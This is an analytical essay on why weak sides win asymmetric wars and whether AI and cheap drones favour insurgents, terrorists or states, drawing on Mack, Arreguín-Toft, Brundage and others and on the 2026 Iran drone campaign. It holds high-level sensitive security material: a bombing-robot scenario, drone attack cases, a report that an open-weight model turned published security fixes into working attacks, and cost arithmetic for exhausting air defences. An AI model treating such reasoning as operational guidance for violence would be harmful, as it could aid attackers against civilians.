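# Asymmetric warfare and whether AI empowers weak and non-state actors

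## Why weaker sides sometimes win wars

Asymmetric warfare is war between opponents with very unequal material power. Typical cases are colonial wars, insurgencies and foreign interventions, in which a state with a large modern army fights a guerrilla movement or a much smaller state. Scholars also call it asymmetric conflict, and they call the two sides the strong actor and the weak actor. These labels depend on the opponent. In 1935, Italy was weak compared with Nazi Germany but strong compared with Ethiopia, which it invaded that year.

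Strong actors win most asymmetric wars but lose many, and in the second half of the twentieth century they failed to win about half. Later writers, including those on new technology, usually start from two general explanations by the conflict scholars Andrew Mack and Ivan Arreguín-Toft. For example, an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences uses both to argue that cheap autonomous systems let weak actors keep up pressure for longer.

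### Mack: total war for one side, limited war for the other

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, observed that industrial powers had conquered places like Indochina with small forces and then lost them with very large ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bigger army wins. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After 1946 the Vietminh, the Vietnamese independence movement, fought a guerrilla war against French rule, and by 1954 France had sent nearly 200,000 troops and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 and also withdrew.

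Mack's explanation starts from the fact that the weak actor cannot invade the strong actor's country, which he thought was so obvious that people had ignored its implications. The Vietminh could destroy a French garrison, but they could not march on Paris or physically stop France from raising and sending another army. The weak actor can therefore win only if the strong actor's government becomes politically unable to keep fighting. The strong actor can invade and usually has. The war is total for the weak actor because its survival is at stake, and its rival factions tend to unite against the occupier. The war is limited for the strong actor, whose leaders cannot mobilise the whole country and at first see no need to. Even at the 1968 peak, US troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25 per cent of the American population.

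A limited war competes with a government's other priorities. When national survival is at stake, people accept that military spending comes first. In a limited war, each tax rise, draft notice and casualty gives people a reason to question its purpose. Soldiers question it too, and Mack pointed to the mutinies and desertions of the last American years in Vietnam. Moral judgement also shifts with the stakes. Mack observed that the firebombing of Dresden caused no outrage in Britain while the bombing of Vietnamese civilians caused a great deal in America, a difference he did not attribute to the British being more callous.

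This difference in stakes is now called interest asymmetry. It leads to political vulnerability, which is the likelihood that a side's public, or rival members of its elite, will force its leaders to stop fighting before they achieve their aims.

The weak actor has to avoid destruction, which means refusing to fight on the enemy's terms and finding cover in a friendly population, a city or a forest. Mack quoted Henry Kissinger's line from 1969, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The weak actor also has to keep inflicting losses. The strong actor can replace dead soldiers and burnt trucks, so these losses matter mainly when they cause political disputes at home. If the strong actor spreads its troops out to hold territory, they are vulnerable to attack, and if it concentrates them, it leaves territory unguarded. Sending more troops eases that problem but makes the disputes at home worse.

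France gave up the war in Algeria even though it had gained the military advantage. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) rose against French rule in 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that the only negotiation was war. Early repression won the rebels the mass following they had failed to build themselves. France eventually deployed 400,000 men. In 1957 General Massu's troops destroyed the FLN's organisation in the Battle of Algiers, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. But his troops' widespread use of torture stirred up opposition in France, and within four years the French gave up the struggle. De Gaulle granted everything the rebels had first asked for, with the support of most of the French public. Mack thought that the war's burden on the French themselves did more to bring this about than any sympathy for Algerians.

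The turning point in Vietnam was the Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across the South. The attackers suffered far more deaths than the defenders. But President Johnson then decided not to run for re-election, and the government for the first time refused the army's request for more troops, which was for 200,000 men. The United States had withdrawn its forces by 1973, although they had not been defeated militarily.

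Mack did not claim that this always happens. The Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it saw its own security at stake and resistance collapsed too fast for political attrition to begin. White settlers, whose own survival is at stake, make it harder for a government to withdraw. Dictatorships can hide casualties and silence protest, although Mack expected a long war to divide their elites too. Events in Portugal supported him in 1974, after he had finished the main text, when officers overthrew the regime and the new government moved to give up the African colonies. He also thought the question for Britain in Northern Ireland was already when and how to withdraw, but Britain never withdrew.

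### Arreguín-Toft: the match of strategies

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, agreed that political vulnerability drives strong actors out of wars, but doubted that Mack had explained when it does so. He objected that relative power is a poor guide to how much a state cares about a war. Britain went to war with two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that its empire depended on the sea route to India, and that the route depended on the Cape. American leaders likewise came to believe that their country's credibility was at stake in Vietnam. Mack's theory also depends on wars lasting long enough for publics to tire of them, but a difference in stakes does not explain why some asymmetric wars drag on and others end quickly. Finally, if a gap in power produces defeat, wars with a similar gap should turn out much the same way in 1830 and in 1970, but they do not.

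The point about interests is less damaging than the other two, since Mack had allowed that a state with more to protect would hold on longer. However, he openly assumed the guerrillas would survive, so he had little to say about why the Vietnamese survived after 1946 when so many earlier resisters had not.

Arreguín-Toft's answer is strategy. A direct approach attacks the enemy's capacity to fight, and an indirect approach attacks its will to fight. The strong actor, whom he assumes to be the attacker, can use direct attack, which means destroying or capturing the enemy's forces, or what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war. Barbarism covers the murder and torture of civilians, concentration camps, and bombing with no military value. The weak actor can use direct defence, meeting the attacking army with its own, or guerrilla warfare, which wears the attacker down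 while avoiding pitched battle. That gives four pairings:

| | Weak actor uses direct defence | Weak actor uses guerrilla warfare (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong actor uses direct attack** | Strong actor should win, quickly | Weak actor should win, slowly |
| **Strong actor uses barbarism (indirect)** | Weak actor should win, slowly | Strong actor should win |

When two armies meet head-on, nothing offsets the larger one's advantage. An army hunting guerrillas who avoid battle tends to kill civilians, whose relatives then join the resistance. Bombing or blockading a country that defends itself conventionally takes a long time and often hardens resolve, as the German bombing of London did. Barbarism against guerrillas, however, can work, because guerrillas need sanctuary and a population willing to feed and inform them. In the Murid War of 1830–1859, Russian columns made no headway against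 Muslim fighters in the Caucasus until the Russians had cut down much of Chechnya's forest and could bring up heavy artillery. Arreguín-Toft adds, citing Algiers, that such victories tend to be worthless if the victor wants to govern the place afterwards.

Delay favours the weak actor because overwhelming power leads people on the strong side to expect a rapid win. When that win doesn't come, leaders can escalate, which requires greater sacrifice, or carry on as before and look incompetent. Either way, pressure grows at home to end the war. Some leaders turn to barbarism to spare their own soldiers, but then risk exposure at home and intervention from abroad. In this theory, the political vulnerability Mack described therefore matters only after an unexpected delay, and the pairing of the two sides' strategies determines whether that delay occurs.

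Vietnam contained all four of Arreguín-Toft's pairings. The United States bombed a conventionally defended North and failed. It destroyed regular North Vietnamese units in open battle, lost ground to the guerrillas when it fought them with artillery and air strikes, and then badly damaged them with the Phoenix programme, which killed their leaders. On Arreguín-Toft's reading, it had beaten the North militarily by 1969, but it left four years later. Adrien Schu, reviewing the later book version for the French Ministry of Defence, took this as a concession that refutes the theory. He argued that if the United States won the last pairing and still lost the war, willingness to continue decided the outcome. That seems right for Vietnam, and it brings the explanation of that war considerably closer to Mack's. Arreguín-Toft can reply that victory came too late, but the pairings would then explain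 only the delay, and the theory would still need another reason why one side gave up before the other.

### The measure and the test

To test the theory on more than a few famous wars, Arreguín-Toft needed a measure of power that worked for 1816 as well as 1990. He multiplied each side's armed forces by its population and halved the strong actor's product, since strong states usually have commitments elsewhere:

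power ratio = (strong actor's forces × population ÷ 2) ÷ (weak actor's forces × population)

A war counts as asymmetric if the ratio of the stronger side's power to the weaker side's is at least 5 to 1. Each side's power is its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, and the stronger side's product is halved. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. Half the American product is about 242 trillion and the North Vietnamese product is about 4.9 trillion, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. Arreguín-Toft calculates 49 to 1 for the two countries alone and about 53 to 1 with their fighting allies included.

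The measure is crude. It multiplies population by number of soldiers, which usually rise together, so it makes gaps look larger than they are. A country with only 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its soldiers already passes the threshold. The measure also counts everything a state could have used, and the United States used far less than that in Vietnam. It does not include weapons.

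Arreguín-Toft applied it to asymmetric wars from 1800 to 1998, classifying each by the strategies used. His data came from Correlates of War, a standard catalogue of wars since 1816, with some additions. Strong actors won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but weak actors won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches were opposite. A link that strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average and opposite-approach wars 4.86, which fits the argument about delay. He also checked whether outside help for the weak actor explained the link. Among weak actors who had none, success was still three times as likely when the approaches were opposite.

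The result is probably real, but it rests on few wars. The book version, with nearly the same cases, has only 22 opposite-approach wars against 151 same-approach ones, so the 63 per cent represents about 14 wars. The coding also raises doubts. Stalemates and unfinished wars count as losses for the strong actor, so Korea in 1950–1953 is coded as a loss. Where strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft used the final pairing, but a side's final strategy may depend on how the war was going. Some of the best-known guerrilla successes count against his theory. The article's appendix lists Algeria and Soviet Afghanistan as same-approach wars, which on his theory the strong actor should have won. It also lists Vietnam as same-approach, although a footnote in the same article describes it as opposite-approach.

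### The rise in weak-side victories

Weak actors have also come to win more often over time. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), Arreguín-Toft puts their share of victories at 11.8 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century and 51.2 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. He attributes the rise to imitation. After 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and their European allies built mechanised armies on the model of the German blitzkrieg, while insurgents from Algeria to Cuba copied Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China. As a result, direct attackers met indirect defenders more often.

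They did meet more often, but not by nearly enough. A rough calculation, which Arreguín-Toft does not make himself, shows how much of the rise this can explain. Suppose that weak actors always won 24 per cent of same-approach wars and 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars, and that only the mix of wars changed. For 1800–1849, when 5.9 per cent of wars were opposite-approach, weak actors should have won 0.059 × 63 + 0.941 × 24, or about 26 per cent. The same sum for each period gives the last column:

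| Period | Opposite-approach wars | Weak-side victories, actual | Weak-side victories, from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 11.8% | 26% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 20.5% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 34.9% | 30% |
| 1950–1999 | 22.2% | 51.2% | 33% |

The changing mix of approaches would raise the weaker side's share of victories by only six or seven points, but the actual rise is 39. The estimate is approximate because data are missing. Many colonial and civil wars left no record of the forces or strategies involved, and the shares of opposite-approach wars come from 170 wars while the victory figures come from 198. Even if all seven uncoded wars after 1950 had been opposite-approach, the weaker side's expected share of victories for that period would reach only about 38 per cent, which is too low to close the gap.

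Schu reached the same conclusion using a different method. He looked only at wars in which both sides took the same approach, which should favour the strong actor, and found that weak actors won 7 per cent of them in 1800–1849 and 32 per cent in 1950–2003. Strategy still helps to explain which weak actors win, but much of the long rise in their success must have another cause.

### Weapons as an explanation

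Possible explanations for weak-side victories include nationalism and the Cold War rivals' habit of backing opposite sides. The explanation most relevant to new technology is diffusion, the spread of a technology from the actors who first had it to others. During the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers shipped large quantities of rifles, mortars, grenades and machine guns to Asia and Africa. The weapons and the local soldiers who knew how to use them were still there after 1945. Colonial powers came back to find that holding their old territories cost far more than they had planned for. Weak-side victories rose most sharply after the war, which fits this explanation.

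Arreguín-Toft rejects the spread of weapons as the main cause for three reasons. First, the costs of occupation may have risen, but so did the perceived benefits, because in the Cold War even a poor and distant country could look vital to Washington or Moscow. Second, new weapons do not make an army better until it has learned to use them. He cites a 1999 statistical study in which Craft found that arms deliveries during a war did not predict who won it. Third, strong actors were rearming too. Guerrillas got automatic rifles, but the armies hunting them got helicopters and night vision. Arreguín-Toft says his own result holds whatever weapons the two sides had.

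These objections work well against the idea that better weapons let weak actors win battles, but less well against the idea that better weapons let them inflict more casualties. If Mack is right, a weak actor can win without matching its opponent's arsenal, by killing enough soldiers for long enough that people in the opponent's country begin to question the war. Cheap automatic rifles may make that possible even while the opponent's helicopters improve. The Cold War point applies poorly to France in Algeria, whose reasons for staying had little to do with fear that communism would spread. Arreguín-Toft also grants that diffusion is at its strongest in explaining the trend, which is where his own theory falls short. Diffusion could therefore explain part of the rise, though nobody has shown how much. Better data on weapons now exist. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender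 2025) traces the adoption of 29 arms technologies from 1816 to 2023, but it covers only states, which leaves out most guerrilla movements.

Technology may also have hurt stronger sides. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) found that states routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but won less and less often in the twentieth. It attributes most of this decline to the mechanisation of state armies after the First World War. An army that moves and fights in vehicles has less contact with local people, so it learns less from them and struggles to tell insurgents from everyone else. On this view, the equipment that helps an army fight other armies makes it worse at fighting guerrillas. Unlike imitation of Mao, mechanisation could help explain why strong actors won less often even where the weak side's methods stayed the same.

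Later work has complicated the finding. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no link between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, although an army that cannot identify its enemies might be expected to kill more bystanders. This evidence is only indirect, because heavier forces may also fight better, and the two effects could cancel out. Ryan Van Wie, who with Jacob Walden compared American and British units in Iraq, argues that we can learn little from an army's equipment without knowing how its commanders use it.

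## The case that AI favours the weak and the case that it favours the strong

Writers who expect AI to help weak actors mostly argue that software is cheap to copy, so it reaches people who could never buy a fighter jet. Those who expect it to help strong actors argue that what anyone can do with the software still depends on money, computers and trained organisations. Some writers supply arguments for both sides.

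### The case for the weak

The best-known early statement is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), by 26 researchers at universities, AI companies and campaign groups. They looked about five years ahead and asked what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI if nobody built adequate defences.

Several properties of AI matter for security. It is dual-use, since a drone that can deliver a parcel needs few changes to deliver a bomb. An AI system is efficient if it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. A trained face-recognition program, for example, can watch many cameras for much less than the wages of human analysts. Some systems also outperform the best humans. AI can increase anonymity and psychological distance, because someone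 who sends a machine to kill need not be at the scene or look at the victim. New developments spread rapidly because researchers often reproduce an algorithm within days or weeks, and many publish their code. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would, and an opponent can provoke these mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues predicted three changes from these properties. AI would expand existing threats by letting more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. It would introduce new threats, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice or drone swarms too large for human pilots to steer. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. For example, an email fraudster who works by hand can send a crude message to millions of people or a carefully researched one to a few. If software does the research, the fraudster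 can send carefully researched messages to millions.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" presents one of its scenarios for physical attacks as a police report. A cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's own robots enters the building with them and cleans alongside them. When it recognises the finance minister, it drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop where someone paid in cash, but they can trace it no further. The killer never enters the building and needs no escape route. Somebody still has to build the bomb, and the AI in the scenario does not help with that.

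T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University, argued in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016) that large numbers of small, smart and cheap weapons may overwhelm the small numbers of very capable, expensive ships and aircraft that rich states buy. He added that even huge spending on such mature systems brings only small improvements. AI makes the cheap weapons smart by handling navigation and target recognition. In a later paper for the Hoover Institution, he concluded that the military balance was shifting from states towards insurgents, terrorists and criminals. Bases and public buildings rely on walls, barriers and guards, which stop people and vehicles but not small drones.

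Hammes also gave reasons to expect a delay. The ten insurgent groups he worked with in the 1980s all refused the cutting-edge technology the United States urged on them, because they would not risk their lives on equipment they did not trust. Commercial drones first flew in the late 1990s, but insurgents did not use them for surveillance until 2014 or for attacks until 2016. In his view, armed groups mostly adopt what is already common in the society around them.

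*Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020) traces the same pattern back to the nineteenth century. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, distinguishes closed innovation, in which states tightly control a technology, as they did with nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which ordinary people can buy, copy and adapt it. Her main historical cases of open innovation are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Neither was the best weapon of its kind, but both spread because they were cheap, portable and easy to use. The Kalashnikov also became a symbol and appears on the flag of Mozambique. Rival explosives such as guncotton never spread as widely as dynamite. Cronin calls the result of open innovation "lethal empowerment" and expects drones, 3D printing and autonomous systems to extend it. She accepts that states are also gaining power from technology, but thinks their gains lag behind.

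In *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that Cronin's book neglected the harm that technology enables states to do, such as disinformation by political leaders and targeted killing by drone. Cronin replied that the book covers some abuses by states, but that its main question is how non-state actors innovate. That is a fair defence of the book's scope, but answering that question cannot settle whether states or non-state actors gain more.

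Small states are also weak actors, but they have budgets, engineers and allies. Hammes (2019), in *The Melians’ Revenge*, argued that the Baltic states could deter Russia with cheap autonomous drones, missiles and mines. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that countries with plenty of money but few people, such as Australia, Canada and Israel, have good reason to replace soldiers with machines, since many such countries struggle to recruit. If they succeed, Arreguín-Toft's measure of power, which leaves out weapons, will understate their strength. Horowitz's argument hardly applies to guerrilla movements, which are often shorter of money than of fighters.

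The spread of AI software is easier to measure now than in 2018 because developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In late 2026 the best of these trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports an average gap in general capability of four months in May 2026 and a gap in cyber capability of six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025.

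A gap of months is much shorter than the decade and a half between the first commercial drones and their use by insurgents, but it covers only the time until a group can get the technology. The drone figure also includes the time until a group trusts the technology and has learned to use it.

### The case for the strong

Horowitz's small-state argument is part of his wider adoption-capacity theory, which is less encouraging for weak actors. It holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The Soviet Union tried for decades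 to master carrier warfare and failed.

Strong states have a clear financial advantage. Their advantage in organisation is less reliable, because an established force may reject a technology that threatens its most prestigious careers. Horowitz cites the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. A militia has no fighter pilots who might object to such a drone, but it also has few people who can test an AI system and tell whether it will work in battle, a skill that Horowitz expects even leading militaries to need.

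Computing power also favours the strong, because a government with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model that an insurgent group can barely run once. Open release gives both the same model files, but it doesn't give the group more computers. Brundage and colleagues themselves observed that attackers find hardware harder to obtain than software. Hardware is less of a barrier for a group that needs only one copy. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best AI systems within a year or less.

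Replacing soldiers with machines may also make strong states more willing to continue a war. Horowitz argued that AI lets democracies reduce the risk to their soldiers and the burden of war on their populations. If casualties turn the public against a limited war, as Mack thought, an army that loses robots instead of soldiers can keep fighting longer.

The most direct case against dramatic change in terrorism is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for CSIS, a Washington think tank. They expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are usually cautious, because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole network. Their existing methods also work, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian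 expect AI to help most with propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine support, and to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. AI does not supply the trust, money and practical experience that advanced operations require.

States gain from the same tools. Software can transcribe and translate intercepted calls, follow vehicles in drone and satellite images, and connect financial and travel records that analysts would struggle to read in full. Lyall and Wilson argue that armies lost local knowledge when they began to fight from vehicles, and these tools might restore some of it.

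Predicting who will become violent is much harder, because terrorists are rare. If 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning attacks, a system that correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Police who treat them all as suspects may create the kind of grievance that gave the Algerian rebels their mass following. Byman and Subrahmanian think the misuse of AI in the name of counter-terrorism may be one of the greatest long-term dangers.

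Attackers and defenders will both improve, and it is not obvious that their gains cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that growing investment on both sides often helps attackers first and defenders later. One of their models concerns flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, both sides search for them independently, and no new ones appear. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to use is:

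usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones, because the two sides will rarely have found the same flaw. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. The number falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. If a richer defender always finds three times as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker can never expect more than about 8 usable ones.

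Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that as both sides add forces, the advantage will shift from attacker to defender wherever the defender can eventually protect every point of attack and full protection defeats the attack. Until then, the attacker can exploit the gaps. They doubt that missile defence fits this pattern, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. Larger numbers on both sides would therefore keep helping the attacker. Drone swarms might fit, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Terrorism against crowds probably does not, because no government can fully protect every street and market. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) also warned that such forecasts often fail. Before 1914, for example, most analysts missed how far machine guns and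 barbed wire had strengthened defence.

Those who fear terrorism can reply that a terrorist needs only one success, not parity with a state. After its bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the Irish Republican Army said that "we only have to be lucky once". If the police stop 97 per cent of attacks and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts still give a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Similarly, in the software model, when an attacker has found 10 of the 100 flaws, the defender must find more than 90 before the attacker can expect fewer than one that works. AI could therefore make terrorism deadlier even if states gain more from it overall.

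### What either case means for winning wars

One successful attack can kill many people, but it rarely wins a war. Cheap autonomous weapons could help a weak actor outlast its opponent in the way Mack described, by letting a small force keep attacking while risking fewer of its own people. If Arreguín-Toft is right that delay favours the weak, a weapon that only slows a stronger army may be enough for the weaker side to win.

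Hammes similarly argues that insurgents do not have to seize territory if they can visibly keep fighting. But he also blames American failures against non-state actors on poor strategy rather than an inability to solve tactical problems. If he is right, insurgents did not need better weapons in those wars, and giving them better weapons may affect the losses in the next war more than its outcome.

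AI could also shorten wars in the strong side's favour, because constant surveillance makes it harder for guerrillas to hide.

A weak actor that uses longer range to attack the strong side's own territory may destroy the interest asymmetry on which it depends. In Mack's theory, the war stays limited for the strong side because its own country is safe. Hammes expects new technology to let insurgents attack an outside power's will far from the battlefield, for instance by threatening the countries through which its forces travel. But attacks on the strong side's own territory can give its public a new stake in the war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan and stayed for twenty years.

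### Three cruxes

How much AI helps weak actors depends partly on whether they mainly lack knowledge or organisation. If they mainly lack knowledge, AI can supply much of it, and Brundage and colleagues were right to expect many more capable attackers. Byman and Subrahmanian's modest forecast is more plausible if the main shortage is organisation. Hammes's own account of the Islamic State's drones supports this second view, because the group could buy them in shops but still needed a special unit that kept detailed records of its operations. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reported that analysts consider the jihadi movement too fractured to repeat an operation as sophisticated as September 11, although they also think advanced technologies pose equally dangerous threats. AI may blur the distinction between knowledge and organisation, because a system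 that can plan, keep records and carry out long tasks does some of an organisation's work, though it cannot make recruits trust one another.

Defenders can use the same AI tools, and in software they have some large advantages. One fix can protect millions of computers, and open-weight models lag the best closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders with access to the closed models a head start. But fixes help only once users install them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Physical targets such as airports are harder still to defend, because no update can protect them all at once.

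Maxwell Tabarrok takes a more reassuring view. He argues that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, citing the lack of a long-run trend in conflict deaths. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that conflict deaths do not measure that balance. The objection seems right, since deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight.

Added harm sometimes produces political success. In March 2004, bombers killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, three days before an election. The government lost, and its successor withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. But the new prime minister had promised before the bombing to withdraw them, and the old government had angered voters by blaming the wrong group for the attack. Spain could also leave Iraq without endangering itself, whereas American leaders after 2001 believed their country's safety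 required them to fight.

Some attackers do not want concessions. Byman and Subrahmanian worry most about cults and nihilistic individuals who seek mass death and have no supporters to lose. Political failure would not deter them, and even a modest increase in their capabilities could be dangerous.

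## What drones have changed on the battlefield

Armies and armed groups have used small drones in combat for about a decade, so they are the best available test of whether cheap technology helps weak actors. Their record is less informative about AI, because most of the drones that did serious damage used little or none.

Cheap aircraft, remote piloting and AI are separate developments, though commentary often treats them as one. Cheap aircraft let a group buy many and afford to lose them. Remote piloting lets someone steer an explosive into a target from a safe distance, but the pilot needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. AI here means software that recognises a target in camera images, navigates without satellite signals, or guides the drone through the last seconds of flight after jamming has cut the link. Beneath a photograph of Iran's Shahed drones, *How AI is changing the nature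 of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) reports a forecast that AI will make killing cheaper. But the basic Shahed needs no pilot or image recognition, because it flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch.

### From Mosul to Nigeria

During the battle for Mosul in 2016–17, the Islamic State dropped small explosives on Iraqi troops from quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that hobbyists fly. The attacks relied entirely on cheap airframes and remote piloting. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, recalled a day on which about 70 drones nearly stopped the Iraqi advance, though the Iraqi army still took the city in July 2017.

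The technology had changed little by October 2025, when Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) attacked four Nigerian army positions at once with support from armed drones. Solano (2026) reports in *Drone Terror Rising* that the attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base, but the army drove them back and killed 50 of them. African armed groups mostly fit explosives to commercial quadcopters, so they still rely on cheap airframes and remote piloting. More groups now use such drones. A Moroccan think tank counted more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, 82 per cent of them in the last four months of that period. One researcher whom Solano quotes credits drones with several recent ISWAP successes, although the October attacks were not a success if the casualty figures are right.

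The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, achieved far more with help from Iran, which supplied designs and parts. From November 2023 they attacked over 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, and many shipping companies sent their vessels round Africa instead. By July 2025 the Houthis had sunk four ships, and missiles and explosive boats contributed more to the sinkings than aerial drones did. Cheap drones let the Houthis keep up the threat for months, while Western warships often had to respond with missiles that cost a million dollars or more. AI played no known role in the campaign.

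Ukraine relied mainly on remote piloting when it struck Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Its security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia, and distant pilots flew them at parked aircraft. The service said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. The service also said that AI could take over if a drone lost its signal, but it is unclear how often this happened. The drones were cheap, but few armed groups could copy the operation, which took about eighteen months to prepare and needed agents inside Russia.

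### Iran's campaign in 2026

The largest test came after 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel, at American bases and at the Arab states of the Gulf. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counted 1,422 drones and 246 missiles against the United Arab Emirates alone between 1 and 8 March. Drones made up 71 per cent of recorded strikes on the Gulf states in that week. Most of the drones were Shaheds, which are cheap to build.

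Defenders stopped the great majority of Iran's drones. The Emirates said on 4 March that they had intercepted 876 of 941 (Military Times, 2026). The drones that got through could still do great harm, and Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* describes one attack that killed six American service members. But Iran could not keep up its opening rate of fire. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that launches fell rapidly after the first four days, while American and Israeli aircraft were hitting Iran's launchers, stocks and factories. No militia and few weak states could have bombed Iran's factories.

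Iran did better at sea. The Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, is 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. Viscovich's *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms* notes that ships there face mines, missiles, fast boats and drones throughout the passage. By October Iran had lost its navy and much of its missile force. But Froman's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* argues that Iran had learned to turn the strait into an economic weapon with relatively few missiles, drones and mines. American voters felt the effects through energy prices.

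The United States has not been able to end these attacks. American officials told The New York Times that in the second half of November, Iranian missiles and drones hit at least 15 merchant ships leaving the Strait of Hormuz under American protection. Stephen N R relays their account in *Hormuz turns into war zone*, but the Pentagon calls most of it inaccurate.

This resembles the route to victory that Mack described. But in early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, while the United States blockaded Iran's ports. Shuker and Milburn (2026) were therefore premature when they wrote in July, in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, that Iran was already "dictating the terms of the peace". Drones also account for only part of Iran's leverage, since a country without a strait to close could not have gained as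 much from the same weapons.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The usual argument that drones favour the weak rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon divided by what that weapon cost. Horowitz and Kahn price a Shahed at $35,000, within a range of $20,000 to $50,000, and an advanced Patriot air-defence missile at about $4 million. If one Patriot stops one Shahed:

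cost-exchange ratio = $4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

The defender spends $114 for every dollar the attacker spends. That looks ruinous, but a defender with enough money can afford it. Suppose the attacker can spend A in total and each drone costs a, while the defender can spend D and stopping each drone costs d. The attacker can launch A ÷ a drones and the defender can stop D ÷ d. The defender runs out first only if A ÷ a is larger than D ÷ d, which is the same as:

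d ÷ a > D ÷ A

An attacker can exhaust a defender financially only if the cost-exchange ratio exceeds the ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 2024 military spending at $997 billion for the United States and $7.9 billion for Iran, a ratio of about 126. Even if the United States fired one Patriot interceptor at every Shahed, Iran would run out of money slightly sooner.

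A cost-exchange ratio can be dangerous even when it is lower than the ratio of total budgets, because the side with more at stake may be willing to spend a larger share of its budget. At these prices, each 1 per cent of its military budget that Iran spent on Shaheds would force the United States to spend about 0.9 per cent of its own. A government fighting for survival might spend 20 per cent, and its opponent would then need to spend 18 per cent on air defence in a war that matters much less to it. Poorer US allies are more exposed. Saudi Arabia spends about ten times as much on its military as Iran, and one analyst told Military Times that Gulf states may spend $20 to $28 on defensive fire for every dollar Iran spends on drones.

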